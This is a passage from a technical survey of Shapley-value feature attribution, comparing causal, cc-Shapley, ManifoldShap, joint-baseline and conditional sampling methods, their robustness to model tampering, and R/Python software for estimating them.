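The arithmetic is correct, but every two-player Shapley value averages over two orders of arrival, and reading those orders as causal stories is an interpretation. Someone can learn that $x_2$ is 1 and raise their guess about $x_1$ without assuming that either feature causes the other, just as they can expect rain when a barometer falls without thinking the barometer causes it. The objection holds against reading a conditional score as the effect of changing a feature, but it doesn't show that the score is wrong as a measure of information.

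### Separating influence from correlation

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, try to keep the real effects of one feature on another while leaving out mere correlation. They define

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big],$$

which looks like the formula of Janzing and colleagues, except that the intervention takes place in the world and not at the model's input. Setting a feature changes the features it causes, but not its own causes. The removed features therefore come from the distribution they would have after such a change.

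The result depends on how the features are related. The table applies this definition to the model that outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, with the same 90% agreement and input (1,1).

| Why the features agree | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.2) |
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0) |
| Both have a common cause | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0) |
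| Each influences the other | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.2) |

The ignored feature gets credit only if changing it would change $x_1$. Heskes and colleagues split each score into a direct effect, which comes from the model's use of the feature, and an indirect effect, which comes from shifts in other features. Here the 0.2 is entirely indirect. Marginal values contain only direct effects.

The main example for causal Shapley values is a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. It predicted 6,117 rentals for October 10, 2012, and 6,241 for December 3, and both days were about 13 °C. Marginal Shapley values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based mostly on temperature. Causal Shapley values gave different explanations because they also credited the season, and 13 °C is cool for October in Washington but warm for December.

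This approach requires knowledge that the data alone do not provide. The user has to specify at least a partial causal order, such as season before weather, and decide whether features at the same level influence each other or share a cause. A mistake here can move credit to the wrong feature.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, address another kind of misleading correlation, using the example of a blood glucose test taken after breakfast. The reading is about 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate in the meal, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. Breakfast is unrelated to diabetes in this example, but a reading of 125 fits both a diabetic who ate no carbohydrate (85 + 40) and a healthy person who ate 100 grams (85 + 0.4 × 100). Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, so ordinary conditional Shapley values make a large breakfast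 seem to protect against the disease.

Statisticians call this collider bias. Two independent causes become correlated once someone fixes the value of their common effect, which here is the glucose reading. cc-Shapley avoids it by setting the other features instead of observing them. The contribution of feature $X_j$ in the context $S$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X_j, do(S)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(S)\big],$$

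where $Y$ is now the real outcome, diabetes, and not a model's output. The method averages these contributions with the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets the glucose reading by hand, the reading no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast carries no information about the disease and gets zero. Glucose keeps its credit. Knowing what the patient ate makes the reading more informative, and the benefit of this now goes to glucose.

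In a simulated example, the correction also reversed an apparent protective effect of a high body mass index. On real protein measurements, it kept a weak positive association that ordinary Shapley values had blurred or reversed. But the method needs a causal graph and two fitted models for each combination of feature and context. Its scores no longer add up to a fixed total, because it treats the feature under study differently from the others.

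Martin and Haufe criticize the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues for still giving breakfast a negative score. That score is misleading about diabetes but accurate about the model. The best predictor of diabetes in this example subtracts 0.4 from the glucose reading for every gram of carbohydrate, so for a reading of 125 its estimated probability of diabetes falls from over 99% with no carbohydrate to almost zero with 100 grams. cc-Shapley is a method for studying the disease, and it gives breakfast a score of zero even though this predictor relies on it heavily. The conditional version does the reverse, giving credit to an input the model ignores.

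### Rankings that change with retraining

A feature's score can also change because someone trains the model again. If two features are nearly interchangeable, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first and another a model that relies mostly on the second. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of the features can then have all three of these properties:

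- Faithful: it places one feature above another whenever the model's score for it is higher.
- Stable: it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- Complete: it decides every pair of features, with no ties.

The theorem assumes only that, for two features in a correlated group, some pair of models scores them in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking has to put the same one first for both models. But one of the models gives the other feature a higher score, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. "Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than in the dispute over value functions. It means only that the ranking matches the order of the model's scores, not that the scores describe the model well.

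Caraker and colleagues argue that the Rashomon property holds in practice if the features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure is random, with no built-in preference between them. Each order of the features is then equally likely. Feature rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They propose averaging the scores over 25 or more models and reporting ties. The averaged scores describe what the training procedure tends to produce, not what one deployed model does.

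Switching to conditional values doesn't always help. Caraker and colleagues prove that the impossibility still applies if the two features have equal causal effects on the outcome and symmetrical positions in the causal graph. If the effects differ, conditional values may determine the order, but the difference has to be larger when the correlation is stronger. Their simulations do not establish how large. With a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients that differ by 0.2, the order flipped 48% of the time in one simulation and never in another. The experiments that compare SHAP variants used the "interventional" mode of the SHAP software, so they did not test conditional values.

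The theorem concerns only the order of the scores, not the size of the gap between them. Two models that agree on all data get the same conditional scores, so the ranking cannot reverse between them. If they agree on nearly all data, the ranking can reverse, but the scores change only a little. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree in 99% of records. On the input (1,1), the conditional scores are (0.255, 0.245) for the model that outputs $x_1$ and (0.245, 0.255) for the model that outputs $x_2$. The marginal scores are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Both versions reverse the ranking, but the conditional scores change by only 0.01.

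## Keeping queries near the data without conditioning

Marginal sampling runs the model on records that could not exist, and conditional sampling gives credit to features the model ignores. Two methods try to avoid both faults by drawing the removed features without regard to the known ones, then limiting the influence of unrealistic records. ManifoldShap discards those records. The joint baseline method keeps them but multiplies the model's output on each one by how common such records are.

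### Discarding unrealistic records

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, define ManifoldShap's value function as

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}\big],$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is a region of input space in which data are dense. Computing it takes three steps:

1. Estimate the region $\mathcal{Z}$ from the data.
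2. Set the known features to $x_S$ and draw the removed ones from the distribution they have after that intervention.
3. Discard every resulting record outside $\mathcal{Z}$, and average the model's output over the others.

If the intervention only edits the model's inputs, as Janzing and colleagues propose, step 2 is ordinary marginal sampling. The value function is then a ratio of two marginal averages:

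$$v(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,\mathbb{1}\{(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal{Z}\}\big]}{\mathbb{P}\big((x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal{Z}\big)},$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for records inside the region and 0 for the rest. Existing code for marginal values therefore needs only one addition, a classifier that decides whether a record is in the region.

For example, suppose two features can each be 0, 1 or 2. Of every 30 records, 9 are (0,0), 8 are (1,1), 9 are (2,2), and the other four are (0,1), (1,0), (1,2) and (2,1). The combinations (0,2) and (2,0) never occur. The model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. An altered model also outputs $x_1$, except on (0,2), where it outputs 9. The table shows explanations of the output on (2,2), where $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of seven combinations that occur.

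| | $v$ with $x_2$ known | Scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Scores for the altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| ManifoldShap | 1.5 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Conditional | 1.9 | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.55, 0.45) |

When only $x_2 = 2$ is known, the marginal version draws 0, 1 and 2 equally often for $x_1$. ManifoldShap discards the draws of 0, because (0,2) is outside the region, and averages the other two to get 1.5. The conditional version also accounts for (2,2) being nine times as common as (1,2), which gives 1.9. So the alteration doesn't affect ManifoldShap, which also gives the ignored feature less credit than the conditional version. The remaining credit comes from the shape of the region, since knowing that $x_2$ is 2 still rules out $x_1 = 0$.

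### Choosing the region

One way to find the region is to train a classifier to tell real records from artificially altered ones, as Slack and colleagues did to build their attack. Another is to estimate the density of the data and keep the points where it exceeds a threshold. For tables with few columns, Taufiq and colleagues suggest kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every record and sums them. Its squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ for $n$ records and $d$ features, so halving it takes 4 times as much data with 4 features and 64 times as much with 20. For wider tables they use a variational autoencoder, a generative model that gives a lower bound on the density at any point.

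Density values are hard to interpret and vary greatly between datasets, so users choose what share of the data to keep, such as 99.9%, and set the threshold to match.

The choice of threshold strongly affects the scores. In the example, a threshold that excludes the four rare combinations leaves only (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2). Each feature then determines the other, and the scores become (0.5, 0.5), an even higher score for the ignored feature than in the conditional version. With no threshold, the scores are the marginal ones, (1, 0). Taufiq and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When two features had a correlation of 0.99, the dense region was a thin strip, and ManifoldShap behaved much like the conditional version. In another simulation, where one feature followed a sine curve of the other, the ignored feature's scores were no longer concentrated around zero once the region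 covered only 80% of the data.

A thin region also makes sampling slow, because most draws land outside it. With an exact constraint, such as the formula for body mass index, almost no draws would land inside, so the user has to widen the region to include records that slightly violate the constraint.

### What the restriction guarantees

For every coalition, the ManifoldShap value function averages model outputs only inside $\mathcal{Z}$. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ there, their value functions also differ by at most $\delta$, however much the models differ elsewhere. A Shapley value averages differences between two such values, so the models' Shapley values differ by at most $2\delta$. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that no other sampling distribution with this kind of guarantee is closer to the unrestricted interventional one in total variation (the largest gap between the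 probabilities that two distributions give to any event).

The scores now add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output inside the region. If two models are added together, each feature's score is still the sum of its scores for the separate models. Two features count as symmetric only if swapping them leaves the model, the data and the region unchanged.

The stronger Dummy axiom, which gives zero to any feature the model ignores, holds only under a restrictive condition. With marginal sampling, Taufiq and colleagues prove it for box-shaped regions, where each feature has its own range and no constraint links them, but correlated features rarely fill such a region. They defend the exception by pointing out that a function equal to $f$ inside the region and zero outside it agrees with $f$ on the inputs that matter, yet may depend on a feature that $f$ ignores.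 This is close to Frye and colleagues' argument for conditional values. That argument conflicts with the Dummy axiom, so ManifoldShap could not have satisfied both.

### Tests of ManifoldShap

In the main experiment, $x_1$ and $x_2$ were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.85, and the model's output was $x_1$. Taufiq and colleagues then altered the model by adding $5x_2$ to its output outside a region that held 99.9% of the data. Both models had a test error of zero. For 500 records, the researchers checked how often each value function gave $x_2$ a larger absolute score than $x_1$.

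For the original model, the unrestricted interventional version never did so, ManifoldShap did for 4% of records, and the conditional version did for more than 30%. For the altered model, the share rose to more than 50% for the unrestricted version but only to about 10% for ManifoldShap, the lowest of all the methods compared. ManifoldShap's scores would have been the same for both models if it had used exactly the region where they agree, so its rise from 4% to about 10% presumably reflects errors in sampling or in estimating that region.

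ManifoldShap also worked well on tables of 100 to 500 features, where every pair had a correlation of 0.9. For more than 80% of records, it gave the top rank to the only feature that mattered. The unrestricted version gave the top rank to the feature used in the alteration for more than 90% of records.

The researchers also repeated Slack and colleagues' attack on the COMPAS and crime data, but this time the harmless classifier used two invented columns correlated with race. Both the marginal and the conditional version ranked an invented column first more often than they ranked race first. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most records and never ranked an invented column first. The test favored ManifoldShap, which used the same region that determined when the classifier switched to the invented columns. A real auditor would have to guess that region's boundary.

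### Conditional values can be manipulated too

The other approach starts from a weakness in the conditional version. Yeh and colleagues prove that conditional values, even when computed exactly, can change greatly when someone alters the model only where data are sparse. In their example, the model outputs $x_1$, one of two independent, normally distributed features. The record to be explained has an extreme value of $x_2$, and the altered model adds a constant $C$ to its output whenever $x_2$ has that value. Such records are very rare, but conditioning on $x_2$ averages over only those records, so the value of knowing $x_2$ jumps from 0 to $C$.

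In that example the prediction being explained also changes, so the explanation should change. But the problem remains when the prediction stays the same. Suppose that of every 1,000 records, 499 are (0,0), 499 are (1,0), one is (0,1) and one is (1,1). The original model outputs $x_1$, and the altered one outputs 5 instead of 1 on (1,1). Both output 0 on (0,1), the record to be explained.

| | Original model | Altered model |
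|---|---|---|
| Conditional $v$ with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.504 |
| Conditional $v$ with $x_1$ known | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional $v$ with $x_2$ known | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Conditional $v$ with both known | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | −0.5 | −1.502 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0 | 0.998 |

Changing the output on one record in 1,000 made an irrelevant feature look very important because that record makes up half of the records with $x_2 = 1$. Conditioning protects an explanation from the model's behaviour on a combination of values that is rare among records sharing the known values, but not if the known value is itself rare.

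This narrows the claim that conditioning makes explanations safe. Frye and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here because the two models differ slightly on real data. An audit of typical records would still be fairly safe because Miroshnikov and colleagues proved a bound on the average change. People with unusual values get the least protection, though they may have the most reason to ask for an explanation. According to *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), even without an attacker, a tiny change to the input, model or data can make conditional scores jump unless the model is smooth, the conditional densities are continuous and the estimates are stable.

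ManifoldShap doesn't solve this problem. Its region must include the record being explained, and any density threshold low enough to include (0,1) also includes (1,1), which is equally rare. The region then covers all four combinations. Because the features are independent, the ManifoldShap scores equal the conditional ones.

### Weighting by density

Yeh and colleagues propose the joint baseline value function,

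$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}),$$

where $x'$ is a fixed baseline that supplies the removed features and $p$ is the density of the data. A second version averages this product over many baselines. Conditional averaging divides by the density of the known values, $p(x_S)$, which is what magnifies the influence of rare records. The joint baseline leaves out that division. If an alteration to the model, multiplied by the density, never exceeds $\epsilon$ at any input, then no $v(S)$ changes by more than $\epsilon$.

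They derive the formula from axioms about the value function itself:

- Linearity: $v$ is linear in the model and in the density.
- Symmetry: features that the model, density, input and baseline treat alike are interchangeable.
- Dummy: a feature adds nothing if neither the model nor the density depends on it.
- Null: with nothing known, $v$ depends only on the model's output and the density at the baseline.
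- Efficiency: $v$ with everything known minus $v$ with nothing known equals $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$.
- Set relevance: $v(S)$ depends only on inputs that share the known values $x_S$.
- Robustness: a change to the model that is small after multiplying by the density has a correspondingly small effect on $v$.

Set relevance, Dummy and Null imply that $v(S)$ depends only on $f$ and $p$ at the single input $(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$. Linearity then makes $v(S)$ a constant times their product, and Efficiency sets the constant to 1. The proof is short because the axioms already contain most of the result. This form of Efficiency makes the scores add up to a difference in $f \cdot p$, so someone who wants them to add up to a difference in predictions would reject it.

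The rare-record example shows the drawback. With (1,0) as the baseline, the joint baseline scores on (0,1) are (−0.25, −0.249) for the original model and (−0.252, −0.247) for the altered one. The alteration barely changes the scores, but $x_2$ gets half the credit from a model that doesn't use it, because setting $x_2$ to 1 makes the record much rarer.

Taufiq and colleagues give a more extreme case. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard normal variables and let the model output $\exp(x_1^2/2)$. Multiplying this output by the density cancels $x_1$ and leaves a function of $x_2$ alone. The joint baseline score of $x_1$ is then zero for every input, even though $x_1$ is the only feature the model uses.

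### The attack on census data

To test robustness, Yeh and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, after adding a bias linked to recorded sex. They then trained it further so that its output depended on sex in the opposite direction where data were sparse. The altered network matched the original's predictions on over 99% of test records. The average score for sex over 100 people became negative under the marginal version and under a single fixed baseline. It fell by more than half under two estimates of the conditional version, but only slightly under the joint baseline.

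The results for the conditional version are weaker evidence than the proof. One estimate used a surrogate, a second model trained to predict the network's output from partial inputs, and the researchers tampered with the surrogate. Its validation error hardly changed, from 0.0278 to 0.0277, so a user would probably not notice. But an auditor who trained their own surrogate would avoid this attack. The other estimate weighted samples by an approximate density that never reached zero, so unrealistic records could still influence the average.

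The joint baseline also needs a density estimate. To get one, Yeh and colleagues train a classifier to tell real records from records spliced with the baseline. If the classifier gives a record a probability $c$ of being real, the record's density is proportional to $c/(1-c)$. For images from 50 ImageNet classes, training the classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate.

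They then removed the highest-scoring pixels from 50 images and measured how fast the model's output fell, using the area under the curve (lower is better). The joint baseline scored 0.549, worse than the 0.504 of the same method without the density. When they instead measured the fall in the product of the output and the density, which is the quantity the joint baseline's scores describe, it did better, with 0.207 against 0.27.

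A better density estimate would not remove this difference. Taufiq and colleagues compared the two approaches on tabular data with 50 highly correlated features. Their model used only $x_1$ on nearly all the data. ManifoldShap ranked $x_1$ first for 79% to 81% of records, whether the density estimate was poor, good or exact. The averaged version of the joint baseline ranked it first for 10% to 18% of records, and for 13% with the exact density.

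## Sampling missing features from learned conditional distributions in tabular data

The small examples so far had a known distribution. A real table has a limited number of records, and often none matches the known features exactly. To compute conditional Shapley values, an analyst first has to estimate how the missing features vary given the known ones.

### The Monte Carlo estimate

For each coalition $S$, the standard recipe draws $K$ sets of values for the removed features from an estimate of $p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$. It joins each set to the known values, runs the model on the $K$ completed records, and averages the outputs:

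$$\hat v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S, x_{\bar S}^{(k)}\big).$$

The full and empty coalitions need no draws. With ten features, that leaves 1,022 coalitions, so making 1,000 draws for each requires about a million model runs to explain one prediction. The Shapley formula or Kernel SHAP's regression then turns the estimates into scores.

The estimate can be wrong for two reasons. The first is sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. If the model's outputs on the completed records have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 1,000 draws has a standard error of about 0.006. The second is error in the estimated distribution, which more draws do not reduce.

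Sampling noise can also cause bias. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) studies scores for a whole dataset that depend on the squared difference between $f(x)$ and $v(S)$. Noise in $\hat v(S)$ inflates this square on average by the variance of the outputs divided by the number of draws. Gnasso splits the draws into two halves, computes the difference with each half, and multiplies the two differences. This removes the bias because their errors are independent.

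### Borrowing values from similar records

Averaging over exact matches, as Sundararajan and Najmi did with the diabetes data, fails when few patients share the same measurements. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, instead weight the training records by their similarity to the explained record $x^*$. The distance to record $x^i$ uses only the known features:

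$$D_S(x^*, x^i) = \sqrt{\frac{(x^*_S - x^i_S)^T\, \Sigma_S^{-1}\, (x^*_S - x^i_S)}{|S|}},$$

where $\Sigma_S$ is the covariance matrix of those features. With one known feature, this is simply the difference in standard deviations. Each record then gets the weight

$$w_S(x^*, x^i) = \exp\left(-\frac{D_S(x^*, x^i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The method fills in the removed features with values from the records with the largest weights, using enough records to cover, for example, 90% of the total weight. It runs the model on each combination of known and filled-in values and computes a weighted average of the outputs.

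The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose height is the only known feature and has a standard deviation of 10 cm. With $\sigma = 0.1$, height differences of 1, 2 and 3 cm give weights of 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01. A small bandwidth uses only close matches, which keeps the bias low but makes the average noisy. A large one reduces the noise by including less similar people. As $\sigma$ grows without limit, all the weights become equal and the method becomes marginal sampling.

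Aas and colleagues choose the bandwidth $\sigma$ with a version of the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes both poor fit and excessive flexibility. Choosing it separately for every coalition and every explained record is slow. Using one bandwidth for all coalitions of the same size gave similar accuracy in their tests, and in some experiments a fixed value of 0.1 did as well or better.

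Close matches become scarce as the number of known features grows. In a table of 2,000 records with independent, normally distributed features, about 470 records lie within 0.3 standard deviations of a person who is average on every feature when only one feature is compared. About 26 are that close on three features at once, and one or two on five. The estimate then depends on very few records, and a wider bandwidth would only add less similar people. Correlations between the known features slow this decline. In experiments by Aas and colleagues, the method worked very well with up to about three known features, but Gaussian and copula models worked better with more.

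### Gaussian and copula models

If the features follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the removed features are also Gaussian given the known ones, with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{\bar S} + B\,(x^*_S - \mu_S) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S} - B\,\Sigma_{S\bar S},$$

where $B = \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ gives the expected change in each removed feature per unit of each known one. The subscripts pick out blocks of the covariance matrix, so $\Sigma_{\bar S S}$ holds the covariances between removed and known features. The analyst estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ once from the training data, and the formulas then give the distribution for every coalition.

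Suppose heights have a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10, weights have a mean of 70 kg and a standard deviation of 15, and their correlation is 0.6. The covariance is 0.6 × 10 × 15 = 90. For someone 190 cm tall, the expected weight is 70 + (90/100) × 20 = 88 kg. The variance falls from 225 to 225 − 90²/100 = 144, so the standard deviation is 12 kg. If a model outputs 1 for anyone over 100 kg and 0 for everyone else, 16% of the conditional draws produce a 1, so $v$ with only height known is 0.16, compared with 0.02 for marginal draws.

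A Gaussian model assumes that expected weight rises in a straight line with height and that the spread around the line is the same at every height. It also has a single peak, so if a population consisted only of short, light people and tall, heavy people, the fitted model would also generate people of medium build.

A Gaussian copula relaxes part of this assumption. It keeps each feature's own distribution and uses the Gaussian model only for the dependence between features. Suppose an applicant's income is known and savings are missing:

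1. Convert each value to its percentile, then to the point at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution. An income at the 84th percentile becomes a score of 1.
2. Draw the missing score from the conditional Gaussian distribution. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.6, the savings score has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8.
3. Convert the drawn score back to an amount. A score of 0.6 is at the 73rd percentile, so it becomes the amount at the 73rd percentile of savings in the data.

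The draws therefore keep the skewed shape of the savings data and stay within its range. But the copula can miss some kinds of dependence, such as two features that move together only at high values. Vine copulas are more flexible because they build the joint distribution from many two-variable pieces. *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (Aas, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which vine copulas came closer to the true Shapley values than the competing methods. For the dataset-level scores, Gnasso proves that choosing the wrong family of copulas causes a bias of at most a constant times the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the true copula is from the best one in the chosen family.

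### How much the choice of sampler matters

Aas and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data, for which they could compute the true conditional Shapley values. Each experiment used ten training sets of 2,000 records and explained 100 new predictions per training set. Every method could use up to 1,000 draws per coalition.

In the simplest experiment, a linear model used three normally distributed features, and the correlation between each pair ranged from 0 to 0.98. Marginal sampling worked well for independent features, but every conditional method beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The Gaussian model was generally the most accurate because the features were normally distributed, as it assumes. When the data formed two separate clusters, borrowing values from similar records worked better than either the Gaussian model or the copula.

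The table shows the average absolute error of the scores in a harder experiment. The ten features had skewed distributions with frequent extreme values, and the model was a set of boosted decision trees. Tree SHAP is a fast version of SHAP for tree models that is meant to account for some of the dependence between features.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 1.182 |
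| Tree SHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Similar records | 0.307 |
| Similar records for up to three known features, copula for more | 0.236 |
| Similar records for up to three known features, Gaussian for more | 0.199 |

The best combination had about a sixth of the error of marginal sampling. The copula did worse than the plain Gaussian model, although it is designed to handle features that are not normally distributed. Matching each feature's own distribution doesn't guarantee better scores if the model still gets the dependence between features wrong.

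These errors measure the distance from conditional Shapley values, so marginal sampling was bound to do badly whenever the two definitions gave different values. The experiments show which sampler best estimates conditional values, but they are no reason for someone who wants marginal values to switch.

Aas and colleagues also explained a mortgage default model with 28 features from customers' bank transactions. Marginal sampling and their best combined conditional method gave similar scores for two features that were almost independent of the rest, but very different scores for two features that depended strongly on others. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk the most under the conditional method and lowered it the most under the marginal one. The true conditional scores are unknown, so this example shows how much the two methods can disagree but not which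 is more accurate.

### Trees for mixed data

The distance and the Gaussian formulas require numbers, but many tables include categorical features such as car type. An analyst can replace a categorical feature with $L$ levels with $L - 1$ yes-or-no columns, but this can greatly increase the number of features.

*Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values* (Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas, 2020) avoids the conversion by using conditional inference trees. For each coalition, the method fits a tree that predicts all the removed features together from the known ones. At each node, the algorithm tests whether the removed features are independent of the known ones, and stops if it cannot reject independence. Otherwise, it splits the records on the known feature with the strongest evidence of dependence. To explain a record, the method follows its known values down to a leaf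 and draws the removed values from the training records there. All the removed values in a draw come from the same training record, so they are consistent with one another.

The significance level $\alpha$ controls the size of the tree. A high $\alpha$ allows more splits, which can fit accidental patterns and leave few records in each leaf, while a low $\alpha$ can stop the tree before it has captured the dependence. With no splits, every record is in the same leaf and the method becomes marginal sampling. Even in a deep tree, the draws ignore differences between the known values within a leaf. If a leaf covers heights from 180 to 195 cm, everyone in that range gets the same distribution of weights.

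In simulations with categorical and mixed features, the trees were often more accurate than the Gaussian model and the similar-records method. Their main drawback is that every coalition needs its own tree, so 20 features require more than a million trees.

### One network for every coalition

A variational autoencoder can learn the conditional distributions for all coalitions at once. It has two neural networks, an encoder that turns a record into a probability distribution over short lists of numbers, called latent codes, and a decoder that turns a code into a distribution over records. An ordinary encoder needs a complete record, so Frye and colleagues add a second, masked encoder that receives only the known features, with each missing feature replaced by −1, a value that never appears in their data.

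To fill in a record, the masked encoder converts the known values into a distribution over codes. The method draws a code from it, and the decoder generates the missing values from the code. Drawing several codes gives several different completions. In symbols, the model is

$$\hat p(x' \mid x_S) = \int p_\theta(x' \mid z)\, r_\psi(z \mid x_S)\, dz,$$

where $z$ is the code, $r_\psi$ the masked encoder and $p_\theta$ the decoder. This integral is hard to maximize directly, so training maximizes a lower bound on its logarithm plus a regularization term:

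$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x')}\big[\log p_\theta(x' \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x')\,\|\,r_\psi(z \mid x_S)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x')\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q_\phi$ is the full encoder, which receives the complete training record $x'$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions. The first term trains the decoder to reconstruct the record from its code. The second trains the masked encoder to predict the full encoder's codes from the known features alone. The third, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the codes close to a simple distribution $p(z)$, such as a standard normal, so that nearby codes correspond to similar records. The full encoder is needed only during training.

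The decoder generates each feature independently once the code is fixed, so the code has to capture all the dependence between features. An exact constraint, such as the formula for body mass index, will hold only approximately in the generated records. The network can also learn the distribution poorly. Frye and colleagues measured the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and the estimated $v(S)$, which is smallest when $v(S)$ is the true conditional expectation. On the drug survey data, this error was 0.0634 for marginal sampling, 0.0536 for the autoencoder, and 0.0436 when they drew values from records that matched exactly, which the ten yes-or-no features made possible. The autoencoder closed only about half the gap between marginal sampling and exact matching.

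The design is similar to the one in *Variational Autoencoder with Arbitrary Conditioning* (Ivanov, Figurnov and Vetrov, 2018), where the decoder also receives the known features and predicts only the hidden ones. Training normally requires complete records, but Ivanov and colleagues adapted it for tables with missing values by always treating those values as hidden and leaving them out of the reconstruction term.

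Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2021), in *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models*, used this version to estimate Shapley values for mixed data. In a wide range of simulations, it was more accurate than marginal sampling, conditional inference trees, and the Gaussian, copula and similar-records methods. With many features, accuracy improved greatly when they hid some combinations of features more often than others during training. No sampler is best for every table, though, and Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, recommend Gaussian-type models when the analyst can specify the distribution almost correctly.

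### Software

Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) present *shapr*, an R package that explains individual predictions with any of these samplers except the vine copulas. Its companion, shaprpy, makes it available in Python. By default, shapr uses 1,000 draws per coalition, and users can choose different samplers for coalitions of different sizes, as in the best combination in the table. With more than five features, it adds coalitions in rounds until the estimated uncertainty in the scores is small enough. For a bicycle rental model with seven features, it stopped after 90 of the 128 coalitions.

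The package also reports the squared difference between $f(x)$ and $v(S)$ that Frye and colleagues used, so users can rank samplers on their own data without knowing the true scores. They cannot use it to determine how close the best sampler is to the truth, because the smallest achievable value is usually unknown. Errors in $v(S)$ for different coalitions can also cancel in the Shapley formula, so ranking samplers by the accuracy of their scores may give a different order.

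Another R package, *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), measures how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy over a dataset, but doesn't explain individual predictions. Its samplers include Gaussian models, conditional inference trees and adversarial random forests, which handle mixed data but take longer to run. The package can combine these samplers with Shapley values or with a conditional version of the permutation test, which replaces one feature at a time with values sampled given all the others.

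Burk and colleagues demonstrate the conditional test on simulated data in which the outcome depends on $x_1$ and $x_3$ but not on $x_2$, which has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. For a random forest, the ordinary permutation test gave $x_2$ an importance of 0.152, while the conditional test gave it 0.004, which was not significantly different from zero. The importance of $x_1$ also fell, from 6.67 to 3.06, because replacement values sampled conditional on $x_2$ stay closer to the real ones.

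Unlike conditional Shapley values, this test never assigns importance to a feature the model doesn't use, because changing that feature alone doesn't change the output. But like other methods that remove one feature at a time, it can give near-zero scores to two features that duplicate each other.

Neither package provides confidence intervals with established coverage for conditional Shapley importances. Gnasso proposes intervals for the dataset-level version. In a simulation with 500 records and five independent Gaussian features, where the sampler's Gaussian assumption was correct, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. When that assumption is wrong, the intervals are centered on the value that the wrong distribution would give.

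## Learning the conditional expectation by regression, and what each route costs

The samplers described so far complete a record many times, run the model on each version and average the outputs. The Shapley formula uses only this average, which a regression can estimate without generating any records.

### Predicting the model's output from part of the input

Suppose someone knows only the features in $S$ and has to guess the model's output with a single number $c$. The expected squared error of the guess is

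$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - c)^2 \mid x_S\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big(f(X) \mid x_S\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_S] - c\big)^2.$$

The first term is the same for every guess. The second is zero only when $c$ equals the conditional expectation, so

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - c)^2 \mid x_S\big].$$

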